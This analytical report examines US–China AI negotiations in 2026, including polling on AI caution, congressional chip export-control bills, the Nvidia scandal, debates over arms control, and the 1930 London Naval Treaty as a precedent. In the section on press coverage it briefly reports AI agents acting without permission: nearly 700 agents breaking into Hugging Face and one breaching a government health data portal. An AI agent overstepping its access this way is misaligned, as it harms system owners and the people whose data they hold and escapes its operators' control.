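Still, the forced-choice questions suggest that in the autumn of 2026 most Americans feared AI without limits more than concessions to a rival, so publicity might have helped an agreement. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 33 per cent were not sure. People who believe China is already ahead have less reason to expect a good result from an unrestrained race.

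### International rules

Americans are less enthusiastic about international regulators than about caution. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 1,022 adults that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs ran with Ipsos. When asked who should have the most responsibility for regulating advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing, only 5 per cent chose international organisations, compared with 26 per cent for a group of specialist researchers and 21 per cent for the federal government. Respondents could name only one body, so some of those who chose the federal government may also have wanted it to negotiate with other governments.

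People who distrust international organisations may still accept a deal with another government. A July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with Beijing, although Republicans still preferred to limit China's rise. A later Council survey again found majority support, including from a growing number of Republicans.

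The most careful evidence on international rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in July 2026. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in three ways:

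- They aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose a proposal about 56 per cent of the time when it aimed at safety and 44 per cent when it aimed at innovation. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. Among the remaining pairs, the result works out at roughly 60 per cent for safety. This is a clear majority, but smaller than the 73 per cent that Reuters and Ipsos found when people in the United States considered the aim alone.

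Participants across the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 points, and government rules to company rules by about as much. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace. American participants had no clear preference either way. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Legislators and officials decide on treaties, and these are the people they are most likely to know.

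### Would people accept a limit if China accepted it too?

"International" in this experiment could mean a deal with Canada, a deal with China or a United Nations agency. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary the partner country, how compliance would be checked, or whether one side would have to act first. No published experiment on AI seems to vary these, though one may exist.

The two polls closest to this question are from 2024, and campaigners commissioned both. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which wants slower development, asked 1,040 Americans what the United States should do with its lead in AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that half would use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 per cent would try to outpace China. The more popular answer would restrain every country, but the United States would impose the limit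 rather than negotiate it with an equal.

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74 per cent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. If that is still true, the easiest way to attack an agreement would be to say that China will break it. But people who distrust the other side also have the most reason to want inspections, so they might still accept an agreement with inspections.

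Researchers could use an experiment to find out which terms people want. One group would read about an agreement in which the United States and China both cap their computing power and inspectors visit data centres in each country. Other groups would read the same terms without the inspectors, with an ally in place of China, or with the United States capping first. By comparing the groups' support, negotiators could learn which concessions would be most popular at home. Reciprocity would probably matter a great deal, as it did to American opinion on nuclear testing before 1963.

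### Military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people on military AI, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The mildest uses were finding supply routes in satellite images and recommending safe evacuation routes. The most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

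That last use had the least support in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, though the paper once gives it as 3.5.) Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite polls that show majority opposition to such weapons. The wording may explain part of the difference, because a system that defends soldiers on a battlefield sounds more acceptable than a "killer robot".

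Jungherr and colleagues then looked at which attitudes went with overall support for the six uses. Believing that AI benefits society was most strongly linked to support. Among people who were otherwise alike on the survey's measures, those who rated AI's benefits one point higher supported military AI by 0.45 points more, and those who were one point more hawkish supported it by 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support, although it did lower support for the fully autonomous system.

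Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. They suggest that some people may want their own armed forces to have AI because it is dangerous and other countries are developing it. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition, found in 2025 that 87 per cent of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within two decades. Another possible explanation is that people who call AI risky simply think it is powerful.

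The result could also come from the way people fill in questionnaires. Those who tend to rate every statement highly would seem both more worried and more supportive. This habit could also explain another result the researchers had not expected, that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI. In any case, the link between perceived risk and support is weak, and a one-time survey cannot show that fear causes support.

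Frightening the public may not produce an agreement, because fear can increase support for weapons as well as for limits on them. It might help a leader sign a pact on civilian models but make it harder to win public support for military restraint.

On this evidence, the understanding that American officials reported from Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions, seems fairly safe from public opposition. It would restrict only the use of AI that people like least. Distrust of China was also not associated with greater support for military AI in any of the nine countries surveyed, including the United States and Taiwan. Governments' own fears about their rivals may still prevent an agreement.

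### How firm are these opinions?

Many people have only begun to think about AI policy. In the survey by Smeltz and El Baz, 44 per cent of Americans said there was too little regulation of technologies like AI and quantum computing, but 37 per cent did not know enough to say. Mentioning quantum computing probably made more people unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Most said they had a basic or working knowledge of AI, but few claimed to know much more.

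Public support for AI development has fallen gradually. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) reports asking 11 new people every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average began to fall around April 2025, and by May 2026 it had dropped from 0.99 in the first month to 0.46, which is still slight support. The 8,551 participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they do not perfectly represent the country. By October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

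Party loyalty may make some of this opinion less stable. Jones found that Republicans had supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, just after Trump's election. He suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party controls the government. If so, a Democratic president could make some Democrats less eager to slow AI down and some Republicans more so.

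Americans already wanted caution in June 2018, when 82 per cent of 2,000 surveyed agreed that AI or robots needed careful management, according to Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In that survey, older people were much more likely than younger ones to call the problems of governing AI very important, but in the 2026 AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The questions differed, but the reversal suggests that the public has not yet divided into lasting camps on AI.

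It is harder to say how well people's views would survive a campaign against an agreement. The forced-choice questions provide some evidence, because they mention competition and most people still choose caution. But they mention competition in only a few words, while a campaign could have trusted politicians and months of advertising behind it. America's New Majority Project reported in 2024 that opinion on rapid development shifted after people considered that China might lead in AI. The group had an interest in that result, but opponents of a real agreement would use the same argument.

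### Would anyone vote on it?

AI has more of the public's attention than New START had in 2010. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But people who follow that news closely may still vote on other issues, such as food prices.

People's worries also do not match what the two governments have discussed. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. A direct line for AI incidents might help with hacking, but it would not help Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job. A cap on compute might slow automation, but negotiators have presented the talks as a matter of security.

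Direct evidence about votes is much weaker. In December 2025, Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, published a poll of 2,257 likely voters about a proposed ban on state AI laws. Sixty-one per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who favoured the ban, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). People exaggerate such effects because the question draws their attention to one issue and their answer doesn't commit them to anything. A Democrat who is "less likely" to support her congressman may still prefer him to any Republican. The poll was also about domestic law, on which Congress can act alone, whereas an AI agreement would need China's consent.

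Another obstacle is that voters who want AI to slow down may see no reason to switch parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought that either party had an advantage on the issue. A president is therefore fairly free to refuse an agreement, and perhaps also to sign a modest one. The danger for him is a small group of opponents who care more than everyone else, like the people who wrote letters against the test-ban treaty in 1963 while polls showed public support for it.

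### The United States, Europe and China

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey allows a comparison, because people in each country answered the same questions in the same month.

| Country | Average agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | International |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | International |
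| United States | 5.40 | Safety | No clear preference |
| China | 5.59 | Leaning to safety, possibly by chance | National |

Support for international rules is strongest in the two European countries, but their governments cannot limit the leading American and Chinese developers. Support is weaker in the countries whose governments could. Europeans can still influence an agreement that the EU joins, through the European Parliament. Opinion on military AI differs mostly between people in the same country. Jungherr and colleagues calculated that only about 5 per cent of the variation in support lay between countries.

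The Chinese figures need more caution than the others. Chinese participants rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales. The high average in the table may partly reflect this habit. Their choices between two proposals are more informative, because they could not choose both. Online panels also tend to miss poorer and rural people. Before weighting, 46 per cent of the Chinese participants were in the highest education group.

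Political caution is harder to correct for. People who fear that officials might see their answers have a reason to stay close to government policy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (2025) found that 90 per cent of people in China wanted their country to play an active part in world affairs, compared with 60 per cent of Americans. The Chinese respondents may have been sincere, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected. The preference for national AI rules is a little more persuasive, because the participants were not just repeating Xi, who has publicly called for closer international coordination.

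## How have American politics shaped the AI talks with China?

In 2026 most Americans wanted AI to slow down, but the domestic pressure that most visibly changed policy was over sales of American chips to China. Members of both parties wanted to restrict those sales, and by early December Congress was close to passing a law to do so. The three main bills would limit what Trump could offer Xi in return for Chinese cooperation, though none would stop him from discussing AI safety with Xi.

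### Who wants what

Americans with a stake in the talks disagree about whether China should be able to buy or rent advanced American chips, and about whether the United States should accept limits on its own AI.

Chipmakers want to sell their chips to China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, largely convinced Trump that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on American technology. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that industry groups lobbied hard against new export controls in September. The group leading the effort includes Nvidia, OpenAI and Google.

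The AI company Anthropic was the notable exception. In a May memo, summarised by the news site Domino Theory, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Some AI company employees want more restraint than their employers do. In June 2024, for example, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

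Safety campaigners and security hawks both support controls on chip exports. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to impose them. Its supporters included FDD Action, which takes a hard line on China, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). The two camps disagree about rules for American laboratories, because many hawks think such rules would help China catch up.

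Senators were divided over the talks themselves, but not along party lines. In May, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supported a dialogue. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and expected it to use the talks to steal technology.

| Group | Chip sales to China | Talks and limits on AI |
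|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | Tighter controls | Oppose binding limits, though some accept narrow talks |
| Chipmakers | Freer sales | Would lose money from a cap on compute |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls | Wants the United States to lead on safety |
| Safety campaigners | Tighter controls | Want stricter rules |
| Members of Congress | Mostly tighter controls | Divided within both parties |

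This is what Putnam called a heterogeneous conflict, since some Americans oppose any limit on AI and others want stricter ones. A president who loosened chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises would please the chipmakers and upset nearly everyone else in the table. If he instead agreed to a compute cap on both countries, he would please safety campaigners but lose the support of the chipmakers and of the hawks who expect China to cheat. Persuading China to accept a larger cut would not win back a company that objects to being limited itself.

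### The midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

That is stronger evidence that AI affects votes than any pre-election poll. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for local reasons such as electricity bills. Voters who oppose a data centre near their homes may have no view on a pact with Beijing.

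Even if every Democrat voted for a treaty, it would need the votes of 11 Republican senators. A bill would usually need four, because it takes 60 votes to end debate. The Democrats therefore cannot ratify a binding agreement alone, but from January they can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money.

The results also gave Trump a reason to seek help for farmers from Xi, because Republicans had lost ground in farming states. At the Shenzhen summit he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that a farm deal could help Trump at home and was easier to reach than one on AI or chips. Domestic politics may therefore have pushed AI down the agenda without anyone opposing an AI agreement.

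### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

Every year for decades, Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and recommends spending. Members attach other measures to it because presidents are reluctant to veto it. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to attach the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before China could. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure with White House support, and that negotiators removed it. That December, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, an older but still powerful model, to approved Chinese customers.

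In 2026, Congress considered three other bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and prevent Chinese companies from renting them in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refused.

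Mast's original version of OVERWATCH copied the rules for arms sales. Congress would have 30 days to review an export and could block it with a joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

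The revised version would ban the sales outright. The president would need a new law to allow a sale during the ban, whereas under the first version Congress would have needed a supermajority to prevent one. Eastland reports that the ban would cover chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, and last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. Lawmakers circulated several drafts, which may explain the difference.

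All three bills had support well before the Nvidia scandal. Mast's committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, and Banks had put OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). During Xi's visit in September, Senator Chuck Schumer and other Democrats held a news conference to demand votes on the measures. Schumer called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" to China. The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow abroad.

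After the election, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, promised to work to keep the measures in the final bill. The White House had not endorsed them but had contributed language on foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The last committee chairman whose approval was needed approved the measures on 3 December, but Congress had not yet voted.

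In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wanted its military spending. That is likely but not certain, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

Opponents warn that the controls will backfire. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He pointed out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of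 Nvidia's spygate* notes that China was investing heavily in its own chips even while it depended on American ones. Selling China more chips might therefore only delay Huawei's growth.

### What the president could still offer

The value of a chip concession depends on which chips Beijing wants. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. The United States would therefore probably get little in return for letting China buy more of these chips.

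Blackwell chips would be worth more in negotiations. Trump told Fox News during the week of the Shenzhen summit that the United States might sell them to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, before the earliest date he mentioned, but a permanent ban would rule out the sale. The length of the ban therefore matters a great deal to anyone bargaining with Beijing, although either ban would prevent Trump from offering these chips in 2027.

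American officials said before Shenzhen that export controls were not up for negotiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If so, Congress is taking away a concession that the president did not intend to make. The ban would still affect later talks, because the Commerce Department can withdraw its own rules if negotiations go well but cannot repeal a law.

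By Schelling's reasoning, a ban on selling the chips could strengthen the American position, since Chinese officials could check that the president had no power to sell them. But the ban would help only as long as China still wanted a deal that excluded the chips. Domino Theory reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact. If China would accept that trade, the ban would rule it out.

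Other supporters of talks see little value in offering China chips in exchange for safety work. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that safety work requires sustained effort and that a government that does it only to get chips will do it badly. He would end the talks if chips were all that China wanted.

### The chip rule before Shenzhen

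The clearest case of domestic pressure changing policy in 2026 was a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule, aimed at Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, required foreign centres serving China to identify their customers. It also required licences for chip exports to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

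Officials had wanted for months to stop Nvidia chips from being diverted to China. Caputo and Curi, citing six sources, report that Trump approved measures to do so in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept delaying them. Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war. Caputo and Curi also report that Bessent confronted Lutnick at a meeting, which a Commerce Department spokeswoman denied.

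On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Investigators already suspected Megaspeed of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang admitted to an affair and resigned in mid-November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations groundless.

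Trump had received a classified memo about Huang's relationship by May at the latest. The information had no visible effect on policy while it was secret, but the rule appeared 18 days after the newspaper story, so publicity probably mattered. There were other new pressures too. Republicans had just lost control of Congress, and the scandal had made technology shares fall sharply. The rule also followed months of work by Bessent, so the press is more likely to have affected its timing than its aim.

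Trump's remarks suggest that relations with China had been holding the rule back. On the day the rule came out, he told reporters that one view in his administration was that "you don't want to insult China". He also warned of a possible "blow-up with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. For most of the year, then, diplomacy constrained domestic policy more than domestic policy constrained diplomacy.

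The rule did not stop the talks. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, and the official Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. The rule also left Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers needed more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). Its effect therefore depended partly on Lutnick, who had resisted it.

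Bessent was both the main advocate of the rule and the leader of the AI talks. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling that work with Beijing on AI risks would not weaken chip controls. This resembles the side payments in the ratification model, in that a president tightens one policy so that critics who consider him soft on China will tolerate another. Unlike the money that Obama promised for nuclear weapons, however, this concession to critics partly harms the other government in the talks.

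### American leadership and "guardrails"

Bessent presented the American lead as the reason talks were possible, saying in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he told CNBC after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

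Trump was more wary of limits. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that on 19 November, at a session chaired by Xi, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that AI's bad elements needed careful management. A day later he promised "joint guardrails" with China.

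This language would reassure hawks at home that the United States was giving up nothing by talking, but it would also signal to Beijing that Washington was in no hurry. Trump may also simply believe what he said. His motive can't be determined from public statements alone. He changed his line within a day, which suggests that his earlier words had not constrained him much. But he had given no details of the guardrails, so critics had no concession to attack.

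The differing accounts of the September deal are also weak evidence of domestic pressure, because the two governments disagreed about what to call the technology but hardly at all about the commitments.

### What the press covered

Reports of AI agents acting without permission gave the incident channel an obvious purpose. In May, Bessent had said the talks aimed to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. During the summer, news organisations reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Trump and Xi agreed on the channel in September.

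Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consulting firm, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. The timing suggests that these events influenced the agenda. But governments could have learned of them from companies and their own agencies, so the channel is not good evidence that the press influenced the talks.

Much of the talk of an AI race came from politicians. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and Mast said when he introduced his bill that America had to win "the AI arms race". News reports repeat such phrases, but polls that autumn found that most Americans put safety ahead of leading in AI.

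Coverage of the affair left less room for news of the talks. On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech about the exchange of testing methods he expected in Shenzhen. He did not mention Huang, but the Reuters report of the speech included several paragraphs on the scandal. Ten days later, he discussed the military understanding and chip controls in a CNBC interview. Reuters led with the understanding, while PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) led with the chips. Bessent said Trump and Xi had not discussed the affair in their meeting.

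The scandal also weakened Huang, an advocate of freer sales. He attended the summits in Beijing and Washington but had resigned before the Shenzhen meeting.

Publicity sometimes hurts the side that seeks it. In January, critics including David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, were resisting the OVERWATCH bill. One source said a coordinated media campaign against the bill had made it more likely to pass, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. A single anonymous source is thin support for that claim, but the committee approved the bill days later.

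### The case against signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks but opposes binding commitments. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* cites two precedents in which the countries that kept their word ended up worse off. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for about a decade, until Japan withdrew and built freely while the other countries' navies were still organised around the limits. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme.

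Other governments could see Japan leave the naval treaties, so the difficulty was how quickly they could respond. The biological weapons treaty had a different problem, a lack of inspections. R Street argues that AI is even harder to check, because it has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage and nobody can infer a model's abilities from its size.

Chips are the nearest equivalent, though counting them does not show how well a laboratory uses them. The Chip Security Act would encourage the tracking technology that an agreement on compute might need. Nvidia and other companies had called this tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But shortly before Huang testified to the Senate in December, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use software that can locate its processors. A law intended to keep chips from China might make a later agreement easier to verify, although it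 would not cover chips made in China.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy), expect China to sign an agreement and break it. They argue that American courts and regulators would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore them. China would also gain, in their view, if an agreement slowed the leading country. They say inspectors could not prevent violations because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

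That last argument is strong against rules on how people use AI, but weaker against a limit on large data centres, which need a lot of electricity and specialised equipment. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not monitor these either, yet they also want the United States to use its control of chipmaking tools to slow China. Governments can evidently observe some parts of the industry well enough to restrict them.

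R Street's advice closely matches what the administration did in 2026. R Street wanted a dialogue, crisis channels and progress towards a consensus on military AI, without enforceable limits. Trump and Xi agreed to the first two and, according to the American account, took a step towards the third. Trump may have avoided terms that such critics would attack, or he may have shared their views from the start.

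### The case for talking

Sheehan agrees that binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, while officials share warnings and testing methods. Sharing some tests for a dangerous ability could help the other side build it. He would accept that risk where the safety gain is much larger than the gain in capability, as with a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

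He does not ask the two sides to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, American experts can ask detailed questions and judge from the answers whether the officials have thought about it seriously. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume the other is ignoring safety.

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the incident channel to cover events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. She told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

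The channel may need more domestic approval than its modest terms suggest. Triolo said both governments would first need systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, that could take a law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill in November to expand such reporting, but her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. If Washington cannot make companies report incidents, it may fail to warn Beijing of one because it does not know about it. This would be a form of involuntary defection, even if no agreement with China had been voted down.

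### Who could vouch for an agreement?

In the arms-control cases, doubtful senators looked to expert colleagues. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members could endorse an AI agreement in a similar way. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members had joined by the start of December. The caucus plans to draw on contacts in industry and intelligence when AI systems fail. But the House does not vote on treaties, and the caucus has no record yet.

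A treaty would need a Republican to endorse it, because the 67th vote in the Senate would come from that party. Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Jim Banks have each led one of the chip bills, so their colleagues would be unlikely to think them soft on China. For the same reason, they would be hard to persuade. James Lankford might be easier to persuade, but his endorsement would reassure fewer hawks.

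Trump cannot rely on the usual advantage of a Republican president. Schumer has attacked him as weak on China, and members of his own party wrote the bills to restrict his chip policy. Chip controls would be a natural concession to offer a hawkish senator in return for supporting the agreement, because they are visible and concern the same subject. But Congress is already close to imposing them, so the president might have little left to offer.

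### Rivalry or domestic politics?

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argued that China was about eight months behind the United States and believed it could catch up. It would therefore reject any limit that might stop it from doing so, whatever American voters wanted.

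McGuire's account fits the Chinese delegation's complaints about chip controls at the 2024 talks. GZERO Media also reports that Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, thinks China wants such summits to be scripted and to produce nothing. McGuire only partly agrees with the critics of signing, however. Dodge and Hochberg say China strongly favours AI arms control because it expects to cheat, while McGuire says it is unlikely to accept real limits at all. A serious Chinese offer of inspections would be evidence against both views.

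McGuire's remedy is to tighten chip controls until the American lead is so wide that China prefers a limit on both countries. This makes his explanation partly testable. It differs from a domestic constraint in what it predicts:

| Evidence | If rivalry keeps agreements thin | If American politics does |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of agreement | Military uses are the hardest | Rules that burden companies are the hardest |
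| The new Congress | Little changes while the gap with China stays the same | Terms change even if the gap does not |
| A much wider American lead | China offers more | American terms stay the same unless votes at home change |
| Agreements with allies | Washington accepts limits that it refuses to China | Washington resists the same limits with allies |

The subjects agreed on so far slightly favour domestic politics as an explanation. The two understandings on limits concern nuclear launch decisions and human involvement in military action, and neither costs companies money or needs a vote. McGuire wrote that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Shenzhen would be a counterexample if its wording committed them to anything specific, but it may be too vague to make either side give up an advantage.

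Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" extends to agreements with allies, which also suggests that rivalry with China is not the whole explanation. But he may fear that limits shared with allies would let China catch up. He may also dislike regulation for its own sake, in which case the obstacle is his own veto and could disappear under a new president even if Congress and China stayed the same.

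Negotiating records would be the best evidence because they could show why the September terms left out the national-security threshold that the American side had proposed for incident alerts. If Chinese officials removed it, that would support McGuire's explanation. If American officials dropped it because companies objected or Congress might have demanded a vote, the constraint was domestic.

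## Is Beijing constrained by opinion at home?

Xi Jinping does not need 67 senators to approve an agreement on AI, and no opposition party can campaign against one. But ministries, companies and the armed forces would have to carry it out, and rivals in the Communist Party could use an unpopular concession against him. Their support can therefore matter even without competitive elections, although outsiders find it much harder to see who is withholding it.

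### Japan and the London Naval Treaty

Japan had elections in 1930, but some of the people who could obstruct a treaty did not answer to voters. Under the constitution of 1889, the emperor commanded the army and navy, and the service chiefs could advise him without going through the cabinet.

When a naval conference opened in London that January, Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength in cruisers and other smaller warships. It had spent months persuading politicians and newspapers that anything less would be unsafe. The negotiators' compromise gave Japan just under 70 per cent overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States agreed to delay building some of its own heavy cruisers.

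Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, whose party had won a large majority in February, accepted the compromise on 1 April over the objections of Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval staff. The main opposition party then sided with the navy and argued in parliament that the cabinet had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command by settling the size of the fleet without the naval staff's consent. Part of the press joined the attack, though some of the largest newspapers supported the treaty. Kato resigned in June.

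Ratification took until October. A council of senior officers approved the treaty in July, on the understanding that the government would pay for other forces to make up the shortfall. Carter and Obama later offered senators similar side payments. The Privy Council, a group of appointed advisers to the emperor, questioned the treaty for weeks before giving way.

In November an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of his wounds the following year. The navy later forced out many of the officers who had supported the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the earlier Washington treaty on battleships, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement for both treaties.

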